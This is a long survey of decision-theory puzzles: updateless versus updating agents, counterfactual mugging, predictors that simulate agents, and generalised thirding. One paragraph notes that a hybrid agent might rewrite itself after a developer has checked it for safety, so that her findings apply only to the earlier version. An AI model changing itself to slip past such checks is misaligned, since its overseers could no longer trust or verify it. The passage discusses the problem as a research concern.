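An agent that stops updating on observations might still hope to update on its own reasoning. Finnveden thinks proofs cause a similar problem. Let Y1 and Y2 be unrelated mathematical statements, each with a 50% probability of being true, and let X be the statement that both are true. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Every copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, and no copy has time to try both.

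A copy that proves Y1 now considers X 50% likely, so if it considered only its own bet, it would accept even odds. Suppose, though, that it expects the copies that prove Y2 to bet as it does. If X is true, both halves have proved their statements, so every copy bets and wins. If X is false, Y2 is false, so only the copies that proved Y1 bet, and they lose. Because twice as many copies bet when X is true, the copy is willing to risk $2 to win $1.

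Before any proofs, there were four equally likely cases. If both statements are true, two halves bet and win. If only one is true, which can happen in two ways, one half bets and loses. If neither is true, nobody bets. Counting each half's stake as one bet, a policy of risking $2 to win $1 has an expected value of ¼(2 × 1 − 2 − 2) = −$0.50. At even odds, the expected wins and losses cancel.

A bookmaker can turn this into a loss with one bet before the agent tries to prove its statement and another if it succeeds.

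| | Both statements true | Only the agent's statement true | The agent's statement false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the attempt | −1.00 | +1.10 | 0 |
| Bet after a proof | +0.70 | −1.20 | not offered |
| Total | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |

The first bet is worth ¼ × 1.10 − ¼ × 1.00 = $0.025 to each copy. The second is worth ½ × 2 × 0.70 − ½ × 1.20 = $0.10 to a copy that counts both halves' winnings, so it accepts both bets, which together can lose money but never make any. If it held the other half's choice fixed, as the narrow hybrid does, it would value the second bet at −$0.25 and refuse it.

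Conitzer's twins, White and Black, were in almost the same position, with a coloured room in place of a proof. So whose choices the agent links with its own seems to matter more than whether it learned something by reasoning or by observation. In a large universe, however, reasoning and observation do differ. Somewhere a calculator wrongly shows "true", but if the copies never make mistakes, nobody proves a false statement. "Someone has proved Y1" then still rules out every world in which Y1 is false, and the wide version still bets at 2 to 1. If even one copy in a billion mistakes a bad proof for a good one, this difference disappears in a large enough universe.

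Finnveden would like to say that an EDT agent should simply keep its prior, but he doubts that an agent with limited time to think has one. He can give a probability when asked, but his answers taken together would be inconsistent. Making them consistent takes reasoning, and the proof example suggests that an EDT agent can't safely update on reasoning. One reply is that linked copies must share the beliefs an agent needs to get started, and that Y1 can't be one of these beliefs because the copies that proved Y2 manage without it. Finnveden answers that this works only if all linked agents start from the same core of beliefs, which he finds implausible.

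Another participant argues that an updating agent would bet sensibly after all, because its choice is also linked to those of distant agents who face other questions. Suppose the calculator case includes a second group of N copies with a different statement, about which the agent knows nothing. Accepting the $1,000 bet is worth +0.88N to the agent for its own group but −4.5N for the other, so it refuses. Its break-even odds fall from 9,801 to 1 to about 289 to 1, and with a hundred such groups they are about 101 to 1. Finnveden concedes that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying, because it relies on something that merely happens to be true, that most bets are small events in a large universe. An agent that faced a decision important and widespread enough to outweigh all the others would go back to counting its evidence twice.

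## Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the agent has no copies to plan for and knows exactly who and where it is. An honest and reliable predictor tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent had never heard of the game before the coin landed, and it will never meet the predictor again.

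Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. The predictor needn't be perfect. If it predicts correctly with probability $r$, whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying is worth $5{,}000(2r-1) - 50$ dollars more than refusing before the toss, which is positive whenever $r$ is above 0.505.

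A predictor that ran a copy of the agent would add another instance and change the problem. This section therefore assumes that the predictor works out what the agent will do without running a copy, as an engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear without loading it.

### Why the hybrid refuses

If the coin lands heads, nobody asks the agent for $100. No instance in that world makes the agent's observation, so the hybrid drops the heads world and gives tails a probability of 1. It then compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses, whereas a fully updateless agent pays. The narrow and wide versions of the hybrid agree because only one world remains, and it contains only one decision.

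The proof that the narrow hybrid follows the advance plan doesn't apply here, because the instruction to pay affects the payoff in a world where nobody acts on it. The instruction subtracts $50 from the advance value through the world the hybrid keeps and adds $5,000 through the world it drops.

If the coin were a quantum device and the many-worlds interpretation were true, copies of the agent on the heads branches would really receive the money, and a hybrid that cared about them would pay. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way on almost every branch.

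The problem also arises without a superhuman predictor. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who knows how she thinks. She loses nothing if he is sure the card is low, 25 cents if he can't tell, and $1 if he is sure it is high. If she always hides her card, she loses 25 cents every time. But a hybrid Alice who draws a low card conditions on that fact and shows the card to save 25 cents. Bob can then infer that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 on half her draws, or 50 cents on average. Demski and Garrabrant note that this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

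### Wishing to be someone who pays

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks us to imagine that the coin lands heads. The predictor arrives, apologises, and explains that it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays.

Another commenter replaces the predictor with a neighbour. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and when two tickets remain, it comes to your house while you are out. Your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. The commenter asks whether you owe him $100. Some people reply that you do, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But repaying Bob also preserves a friendship, which the mugger doesn't offer. Bob also might well have given you a winning ticket even if you wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one, whereas the mugger's offer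 on heads depends entirely on what you would do on tails.

The argument from self-modification doesn't depend on intuitions about debts. Suppose the agent hears about the game the day before the toss, and somebody offers to modify the agent so that it will pay. The change is worth $4,950, so the agent would accept at any price below that. The hybrid would accept too, because it hasn't yet seen how the coin lands and still counts both worlds. A contract would also work. Nesov mentions one with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay the predictor. The hybrid would sign it, and on tails would pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

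This instability matters in practice because a developer who checks an AI system for safety needs the properties she checked to last, even if the system can change itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) studies which properties of an agent persist through such changes and sketches some results for several versions of updateless decision theory. A hybrid agent might change itself after the developer checked it, and her findings might then apply only to the first version.

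### Meeting the coin unprepared

Nesov's agent gets no offer of a rewrite or a contract. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could persuade someone who isn't already updateless to act as if she were, when the updateless choice is, roughly speaking, bad by her current lights. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

DiGiovanni thinks that nothing should make her pay if she has made no commitment to. He takes the same view of Beauty's second bet. *Against dynamic consistency* bases this view on philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you today and you tomorrow as separate decision-makers who happen to share most of their values. Yesterday's you would have wanted today's you to pay, but that matters today only in the way another person's wishes would.

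He illustrates this with a problem about a hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. You would set up a device that forced you to pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why you wouldn't then just pay on arrival, without the device. DiGiovanni answers with a variation. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you both in the city, and the driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. The rescue has already happened, so she has no reason to burn the money, however glad she is that you are alive.

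The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that the driver was trying to predict how you would reason in the city, and he never tried to predict your mother. The dispute is about whether this gives you a reason to pay once you know that you are safe.

DiGiovanni also distinguishes binding yourself from merely intending to do something. If you resolve to go to the gym, you will still want to be fit when the time comes, and that helps you follow through, but no similar desire helps you keep a resolution to pay a mugger. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more optimistic. It points out that telling yourself tonight to get up early can get you out of bed, and it recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It concedes that whether a person could keep such a commitment with her life at stake is an empirical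 question. The builder of an artificial agent has less to worry about, since she can write the commitment into its code.

In one example in *SUDT*, both choices look terrible. The coin and the stakes are the same as in the case of the million strangers, but only one person is asked. The coin has landed heads against the odds, so H saves the world and T destroys it. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have saved the world only if it expected the agent to choose T on heads. T is again the better policy before the coin is tossed, so a fully updateless agent chooses it and knowingly destroys the world it lives in. The hybrid chooses H, but in almost every run the coin would land tails and the predictor would destroy the hybrid's world without asking it anything.

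### Coins from before the rewrite

If the hybrid rewrites itself on Monday to follow whatever policy looks best to it that day, its response to a mugger on Wednesday depends on what it knew on Monday.

| The coin | The agent rewritten on Monday | An agent that has never updated |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor tosses it on Tuesday | Pays | Pays |
| The predictor tossed it on Sunday, but on Monday the agent hasn't heard the result | Pays | Pays |
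| The predictor tossed it on Sunday, and on Monday the agent knows it landed tails | Refuses | Pays |

The middle row relies on the hybrid's evidential reasoning. If the predictor also made its prediction on Sunday, Monday's rewrite can't cause a better prediction, but a reliable predictor will have foreseen the rewrite. In the last row, a rewrite that made the agent pay would simply cost it $100.

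The self-modification argument therefore supports an agent that is updateless from Monday onwards, with a prior that includes everything it knew that day, but not a fully updateless agent. Suppose the predictor says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. Everybody has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been in a position to gain by committing to pay. Only an agent that plans from the prior it had before it first saw the sky has a reason to pay.

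A defender of paying can reply with the "l-zombies" of the previous section. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have asked what you would do under a blue sky, and the blue-sky version of you would have existed only in that question. She would have seen a blue sky, concluded that the coin landed tails, and decided that paying was pointless. Her decision would have cost the people in the real, green-sky world $10,000. You can't use this reasoning without her using it too. The reply doesn't depend on an earlier self having made a commitment, but it persuades only someone who still cares what would have happened under a green sky.

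The general commitment that *Reframing* recommends has a similar gap. It usefully covers predictors that nobody foresaw, whereas *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. But the wording, "whatever it would have been good to have committed to", doesn't specify when the agent would have committed. If the agent already knows that a coin has landed tails, committing last week would have been worth $4,950, but committing today is worth −$100. *Reframing* calls the commitment good by definition, which is true only for coins whose results the agent doesn't yet know.

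### Gains that reach the agent

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems like this one from problems like "Agent Simulates Predictor", in which the agent faces Newcomb's two boxes but has more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out the prediction. If it does so before choosing, it takes both boxes whatever the prediction was. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent decides to take only the opaque box before working out the prediction, it gets $1,000,000.

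Demski calls this "all-upside" updatelessness, because the agent gains in the very situation it is in. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the gains go to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and whether those gains outweigh the cost depends entirely on the prior. A commenter adds that the mugger's victim exists whatever she decides. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a different choice can prevent the situation from arising.

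One further case helps to test whether the hybrid succeeds exactly where the upside is unmixed. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 on either side, and one that always refuses gets nothing. When the coin lands tails, the narrow hybrid holds its instruction for heads fixed and refuses to pay. The wide hybrid plans to refuse on tails and pay on heads, and expects to collect $10,000. But if the coin had landed heads, it would have made the reverse plan and refused, so it gets nothing.

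| Problem and best advance policy | Does this policy do better in every world? | Does the hybrid follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy: cooperate | Yes, 3 instead of 2 | Yes |
| Agent Simulates Predictor: take one box | Yes, $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 | Depends on how it treats the prediction |
| Yudkowsky's green rooms: refuse the deal | No, it gives up $12 on heads and saves $52 on tails | Yes |
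| Counterfactual mugging: pay | No, it costs $100 on tails and earns $10,000 on heads | No |
| Mugging on both sides: pay | Yes, $9,900 instead of nothing | No |

In the green rooms, the hybrid gives up a likely gain because the copies who would lose might be real. It also turns down a certain $9,900, because that money depends on what it would have done in a world that isn't real. Demski thinks a natural design is unlikely to handle mixed-upside problems without also handling the all-upside ones, but the hybrid comes close to being an exception.

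The second row depends on whether the prediction counts as a settled fact. If it does, the hybrid takes both boxes. But the first section defined a possible world as leaving open any fact that depends on what the agent would do, and the prediction is such a fact. A hybrid that follows this definition strictly drops a world only if no policy could lead anyone there to make the hybrid's observation. It then has no world to drop, sees that taking one box goes with a full box, and takes one. Even on this reading it doesn't pay the mugger, because no policy could make the predictor ask for $100 on heads.

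### A coin settled by arithmetic

The predictor can use a digit of pi in place of the coin, as Yudkowsky did in the green rooms problem. Suppose the agent can't work out the digit and gives each result a probability of ½, and the predictor then announces that the agent lost. The hybrid conditions on the digit as it would on any other fact about the world, and refuses to pay. A fully updateless agent has to plan as though it didn't know the digit, which raises the question of how much other mathematics it should pretend not to know.

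*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) introduced updateless decision theory, with counterfactual mugging as its first example. Dai's agent uses its "mathematical intuition" to judge what would happen in the world if it produced each possible output, then picks the output with the best result. Dai called this way of handling mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

Demski illustrates the difficulty with a mugging that depends on whether some very large number is prime. The agent knows various quick tests that bear on the answer, and Demski sees no natural point for it to stop testing and plan. If it plans from too little knowledge, it may not understand the deal well enough to do anything sensible, but if it applies too many tests first, it knows the answer and won't pay.

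A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to make the problem precise with proofs of different lengths. The agent searches only short proofs, the predictor searches medium ones, and determining the coin's outcome takes a long one. The predictor pays out on heads if it can prove "if the coin is tails, the agent pays". The agent finds a short proof that paying yields −100 on tails and 10,000 on heads, for a total of 9,900. It would refuse only if it found a proof that refusing does better, which would require the predictor to reward an agent that refuses. Medium proofs are long enough to establish what the agent does, so the predictor would then have proofs both that the agent refuses and that it pays if the coin is tails. Together these would determine the coin's outcome, which medium proofs are too short to do. So the agent never finds a proof that favors refusing, and it pays.

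The commenter then points out a serious flaw, which is that only we, not the agent, know that the coin is hard to settle. For all the agent can prove, there might be a quick proof that the coin is heads. "If the coin is tails, the agent pays" would then be trivially true of every agent, because the coin isn't tails, and the predictor would also reward agents that refuse. The agent pays only because it can't work out what refusing would lead to. Demski replies that the agent could reasonably guess that the coin is hard to settle, from experience or from cryptographers' assumptions about such problems. The commenter suggests that, in that case, the agent could spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run it. Demski worries that an agent that has thought so briefly may have very poor beliefs and may choose a terrible successor.

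Another participant suggests using the predictor's uncertainty instead of the agent's own. Demski objects that some muggings are bad deals. Nobody should give up money because a predictor once thought it likely that the second prime number was 4. But whether paying is a bad deal depends on how the predictor chose its statement. If it searches for complicated statements that will always come out against the agent, paying loses $100 every time, however uncertain the agent was. If it picks fairly, paying can be part of a good policy even when the statement is obviously absurd. At Nesov's stakes, paying has a positive expected value if more than one statement in 101 comes out in the agent's favour.

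The hybrid avoids these questions when a mugger arrives, because it uses all the mathematics it knows. But it faces them if it can rewrite itself before working out the digit. It would then want to commit to paying, and would have to decide how long to think before committing.

### Caring less about worlds that aren't real

An agent that refuses the mugger may be acting on its values rather than making a mistake in its reasoning. *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011) describes three ways to design a selfish agent. One is to make its values depend on its own perceptions, as in an agent that only wants to see a reward counter rise. Another is to let its values change as it learns, so that it starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed what it has. The third is to give it values that never change and that include a detailed description of the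 agent.

Agents of the first two kinds refuse to pay, and would rewrite themselves if they could. The third kind can be stable, but it can't explain human selfishness, because people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. An AI with changing values would freeze them as they are. A person might instead decide that the changes had been a mistake and rewind her values. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know whether she should freeze her values, rewind them, or keep her way of deciding even though she would have had reason to replace it.

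In a comment on *SUDT*, Dai says he is not totally sure that updateless decision theory is right about counterfactual mugging. Two copies of an updateless agent care equally about the first copy, whereas each copy of an ordinary selfish person would care more about itself. Dai suspects that this selfishness is closely related to the feeling that one shouldn't pay. He also doubts that every selfish AI would rewrite itself, because agents with conflicting aims may find other ways to cooperate and an AI might value selfishness for its own sake.

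Dai has also considered a position in between, in which an agent still cares about a world it has ruled out, but less than before. Suppose the mugger would have paid only $101 on heads. A fully updateless agent would still hand over $100 on tails, because that policy has an expected gain of 50 cents before the flip. An agent that discounted the heads world by even 1% would refuse.

Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent gives to a ruled-out world, compared with 1 for the actual one. If the reward on heads is $R$ dollars, the agent pays when $\delta R$ is greater than 100. This requires a $\delta$ above 0.01 at Nesov's stakes, and above 0.99 if the reward is only \$101. The value of $\delta$ is zero for the hybrid and one for a fully updateless agent.

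This intermediate agent isn't stable either, but it has less to gain from rewriting itself. If $\delta$ is ½, it refuses when $R$ is $150, though a commitment to pay would have been worth $25 before the toss. The most it can lose by refusing a good deal is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{100}{\delta} - 100\right)$$

dollars in advance value. This is $50 when $\delta$ is ½ and $450 when it is 0.1, and there is no limit when it is zero. An agent that found rewriting itself costly or risky might sensibly live with a loss of $50.

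### What full updatelessness costs

An agent that updates can work from its present beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, and different priors can lead to opposite choices. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed another predictor, No-mega, which never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the original one. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and the original predictor otherwise. A policy of paying is worth $4,950(1-p)$ dollars and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p$, so the agent should pay only if $p$ is below about 33%. An updateless agent needs to estimate $p$ even after it has met the original predictor, because its policy also determines what No-mega would have given it.

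Some defenders reply that an agent has no more reason to expect No-mega than a third being that rewards those who pay, so the two cancel. This seems reasonable for creatures that nobody expects to meet. It is less reassuring for agents an AI might really deal with, since some could reward a commitment and others could exploit it. In 2024, Soto argued that no rule works for every prior here. An agent that lets its future actions depend on future information can respond well in some situations but be exploited in others, and it has to decide whether to do so before it has the information.

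Time pressure makes this worse, because if an AI can gain by committing before its rivals, each developer has a reason to cut short the thinking behind the commitment. DiGiovanni adds that people may be making sacrifices to honor commitments they haven't really made. If they could still have decided otherwise, a predictor had no reason to count on them.

*Reframing* discusses an especially harsh example, adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put a live bomb in the left box if it expected you to take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. You look into the left box and see the bomb. Judged beforehand, always taking the left box is the better policy, because it avoids the cleaning at a negligible risk of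 death. A fully updateless agent therefore takes the left box even after seeing the bomb.

A hybrid that treats the bomb as a settled fact takes the glitter. But a hybrid on the strict reading, which let it take one box in Agent Simulates Predictor, can't rule out worlds where the predictor was right or worlds where it was wrong, because somebody could see a bomb in either, depending on the policy. So it keeps both possibilities at their original probabilities and takes the bomb too.

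## Predictors that may be running a copy of the agent

The surest way to find out what a program will do is to run it. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses this method, it runs a copy of the agent that faces simulated boxes. The copy's choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box in front of the real agent. Everything looks the same to the agent and the copy, so neither can tell which one it is.

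This gives a follower of CDT a reason to take one box. If she is the copy, her choice comes before the predictor's and causes it, so taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with a credence of ½ in each, taking one box is worth ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. Taking one box is better whenever her credence that she is the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

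Neal wrote a paper on this idea in the 1980s, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson arrived at the idea independently in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Robert Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, had argued that a friend who could see into both boxes would tell you to take both. Neal answers that if you are the copy, your friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will tell you to take only one.

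A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a later essay with the same idea, objects that a choice that affects an earlier prediction is backward causation, which CDT doesn't allow. Neal replies that the copy and the real agent are two people, and that the copy acts first. The agent is unsure which of them it is, but Neal thinks this is ordinary ignorance, like knowing from family lore that you descend from somebody famous without knowing whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

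The predictor can also be unreliable. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes only that box. The agent therefore decides once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. Halving gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between the two instances, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/4, compared with 1/3 under thirding.

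| Beliefs | Chance of being the simulation | Causal gain from taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 |

The expected value in advance is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both, a difference of $499,000. The thirder's figure for the difference is this amount divided by 1.5, the expected number of decisions, so she always prefers the option with the higher advance value. The causal halver also prefers that option here, but not in every case. If the transparent box held $400,000, the advance values would be $750,000 for one box and $650,000 for both. The thirder would still take one box, but the halver would value taking one box at ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 400,000 = −$50,000 relative to taking both, and so would take both.

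The hybrid agent reasons evidentially, so it takes one box whether or not there is a simulation. A simulated copy affects the agent's behaviour in problems where the agent would otherwise rule out a world.

### A mugger that runs a copy

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor may be running a copy of the agent. *Counterfactual Mugging* specifies only that the predictor can work out what the agent would do if asked for $100. Suppose it does this by running a copy whenever the coin lands heads. It tells the copy that the coin landed tails, asks for $100, and gives the real agent $10,000 if the copy pays.

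If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, someone hears that the coin landed tails whichever way it lands, so the hybrid can't rule out either world. It values paying at ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 and pays. A causal thirder gets the same figure because she has an even chance of being the copy. Both refuse if the predictor is equally accurate but calculates its predictions without running a copy.

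The predictor has to lie to its copy of the agent. If the agent could be sure the predictor is honest even with simulations, hearing "tails" would prove that the coin landed tails, and the hybrid would refuse. But a predictor that honest couldn't have used this method.

An agent may not know whether the predictor runs a copy of it on heads. Suppose the probability that it does is *s*. On hearing "tails", the hybrid rules out only the worlds in which the coin landed heads and the predictor ran no copy. The expected value of paying is then (10,000*s* − 100)/(1 + *s*) dollars, so the agent pays if *s* is above 1%. For a general reward of *R* dollars, it pays when *sR* is above 100. The same condition applies to an agent that knows there is no copy but gives a ruled-out world a fraction *s* of its usual weight, so uncertainty about copies can produce the same behavior as concern for worlds that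 aren't real.

A copy can change the hybrid's choice without affecting the prediction. Suppose the predictor calculates its prediction without running a copy, but a bystander who has no influence on the predictor will run a copy of the agent if the coin lands heads and tell the copy "tails". The hybrid again treats the heads world as possible, and in that world the predictor has foreseen that the agent pays and has handed over $10,000, so the hybrid pays. A causal thirder refuses, because the bystander's copy can't cause anything good by paying. Before the toss, a hybrid agent would pay the bystander almost $4,950 to do this, as an alternative to rewriting itself.

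A causal thirder can accept a bad deal when the predictor runs more than one copy of her. Suppose the predictor asks her for $101 on tails, and on heads runs two copies of her and gives her $100 if both copies pay. Always paying is worth −$0.50 in advance. But a causal thirder who expects to pay thinks she has a 2/3 chance of being one of the copies. She also expects the other copy to pay, so if she is a copy, refusing would lose the $100. She therefore values paying at ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 101 = $33 and keeps paying. The narrow hybrid refuses because it compares always paying with never paying.

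The result also depends on the predictor's method in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. Suppose the predictor runs no copy and the agent treats the contents as settled. The agent would then take both boxes if it saw the $1,000,000, so it finds the large box empty and gets $1,000. The hybrid takes only the large box on the strict reading of "possible world" from the previous section.

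If the predictor shows a full box to a copy and watches what it does, the two readings agree. The copy's choice causes the real box to be full or empty, so the hybrid compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only the large box. A causal thirder does the same. If she were the kind of agent who always takes both, the real box would be empty, so she could infer from seeing a full box that she was the copy.

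| Problem | No copy, observation treated as settled | The predictor runs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Transparent boxes, $1,000,000 in view | Takes both | Takes only the large box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays |
| Mugging on both sides of the coin | Refuses | Pays |
| Bomb in the left box, glitter in the right | Takes the glitter | Takes the bomb |

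The table gives the hybrid's choices. In each row, the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs are the same in both columns, and the choice in the right-hand column is the best policy to adopt in advance. The choice in the last row is the least comfortable. If the predictor works by showing a bomb to a copy, an agent that always takes the left box can expect to face a real bomb in only one in a trillion trillion cases. When it sees a bomb, it is almost certainly the copy, so it takes the left box anyway.

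### Twins and three imagined simulations

A predictor that runs copies of the agent is a special case, since people and programs also resemble one another without running copies of each other. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal thirder could treat every such resemblance as though it came from simulations. If so, the theorem that CDT with thirding is compatible with the best advance plan would extend to all cases of resemblance.

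In the main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora is awakened twice and must decide each time, without remembering the first awakening during the second. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times.

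Dorothea thinks that her twin reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3.$$

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did and, with probability 1/6, did the opposite. Over two awakenings, that makes six simulated copies. Dorothea herself is the seventh instance, so thirding gives her a credence of 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea.

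She can now reason causally. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2 whatever Theodora does. If she is one of the simulations, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. In that case, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at this awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. It helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability $F(p)$, and the benefit is then 3. Overall, cooperating is better than defecting by

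$$\tfrac{6}{7}\times 4p(1-p)F(p) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{7}\times 2.$$

This is zero when $p$ is about 0.36 or 0.88. In advance, a policy is worth $2(1-p) + 3F(p)^2$.

| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Advance value | Would a causal thirder keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest possible | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19, the highest possible | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The imagined simulations therefore support the best policy but also the worst, as thirding did for the absent-minded driver. An agent that chooses among whole policies finds 0.88 directly, without needing a view on whether it exists only in Theodora's reasoning.

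### What simulations can reproduce

A simulation shows a predictor what the agent does on one occasion, but not the probabilities behind the act. This limits how the predictor's behavior can depend on those probabilities if it runs only a finite number of simulations. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and a rival cooperates with probability $4p(1-p)$. The rival never cooperates with an agent that always defects, so it must defect whenever all its simulations of the agent defect. But it must always cooperate with an agent that tosses a fair coin, and all its simulations of that agent will sometimes defect by chance, so no finite number of simulations can satisfy both requirements.

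Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can reproduce a dependence exactly when it is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions that one can write without negative coefficients. Theodora's $F$ passes, despite its minus sign, because it can be rewritten in terms of both $p$ and $1-p$:

$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6}(1-p)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{5}{2}p^2(1-p) + \tfrac{5}{6}p^3.$$

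The degree of the polynomial is the number of simulations needed.

| How the other party depends on the agent's probabilities | What simulations can do |
|---|---|
| A polynomial without negative coefficients | Reproduce it exactly |
| Any continuous function | Approach it as their number grows |
| Any differentiable function | Match its slope at a given policy |
| A function with a jump | Neither reproduce nor approach it |

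For a continuous function, the imagined predictor takes a large sample of the agent's choices, estimates the agent's probabilities from it, and responds to the estimate. As the sample grows, the best policies in the imitation approach the best policies in the original problem. A badly chosen imitation can also make almost any other policy pass the causal test, by adding tiny ripples that are flat in the right places. But for every sequence of imitations, some policies that pass the causal test approach the best policies in the original problem. Cooper and colleagues think it likely that far fewer policies are approached by every sequence than by some specially chosen one, but they don't work out which policies every sequence approaches.

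In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time. If she tries to cooperate with probability $p$, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability $\sqrt{0.8p+0.1}$. This isn't a polynomial in $p$, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. The advance value is $2.1 + 0.8p$, which is highest if Dorothea always tries to cooperate. Always trying to cooperate is also the only policy that passes the causal thirder's test, given a large enough sample at each awakening.

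The generalised rule for self-locating belief dispenses with simulations. Cooper and colleagues call it Generalised Generalised Thirding, because ordinary thirding was already a generalisation from Sleeping Beauty. They use "dependant" for anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a twin or a prediction. Each dependant gets a weight $\rho$ for how strongly it responds when the agent's policy shifts slightly. The agent's credence in being at a particular decision point $s$ is then

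$$P(s) = \frac{\rho_{s}\times \text{expected visits to } s}{\sum_{s'}\rho_{s'}\times \text{expected visits to } s'},$$

where $\rho_s$ is the weight of whoever decides at $s$. A second ingredient translates the agent's act into what the dependant would do. If the agent "is" an unreliable predictor, for example, taking one box might mean filling the opaque box with probability 0.75. The rule works whenever the dependence is differentiable, and every ex ante optimal policy then passes the test of CDT with these beliefs.

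Under ordinary thirding, an agent gives credence only to being an instance that sees what it sees. Cooper and colleagues deliberately drop this restriction. If twins play a prisoner's dilemma in different-coloured shoes, each knows from her shoes which twin she is, and a causal reasoner defects. The generalised rule lets her give some credence to being the twin in the other shoes. In counterfactual mugging where the predictor doesn't run a copy of the agent, the rule lets the agent give credence ½ to being the prediction itself. Paying is then worth $4,950, whatever method the predictor uses.

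The 75%-accurate predictor could work in several ways. These credences change depending on which model we choose, so they are hard to interpret as beliefs about who one is.

| What the predictor does | Credence in being a simulation | Causal gain from taking one box | Gain × expected instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates half the time, otherwise guesses | 1/3 | $332,667 | $499,000 |
| Always simulates, then reverses a quarter of the answers | 1/2 | $249,500 | $499,000 |
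| Runs ten simulations, picks one, reverses a quarter of the answers | 10/11 | $45,364 | $499,000 |

If predictors worked in these different ways, the different credences would make sense. But if the predictor runs no simulations, no fact about the world determines which credences are right. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can always add a simulation that the predictor ignores, so a problem that allows one such set of beliefs allows infinitely many. The choice is always the same because the final column doesn't change.

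### Best policies that no belief supports

The approach fails when a small change in the agent's policy abruptly changes the outcome. Suppose a predictor leaves the agent a bottle of wine, having poisoned it if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

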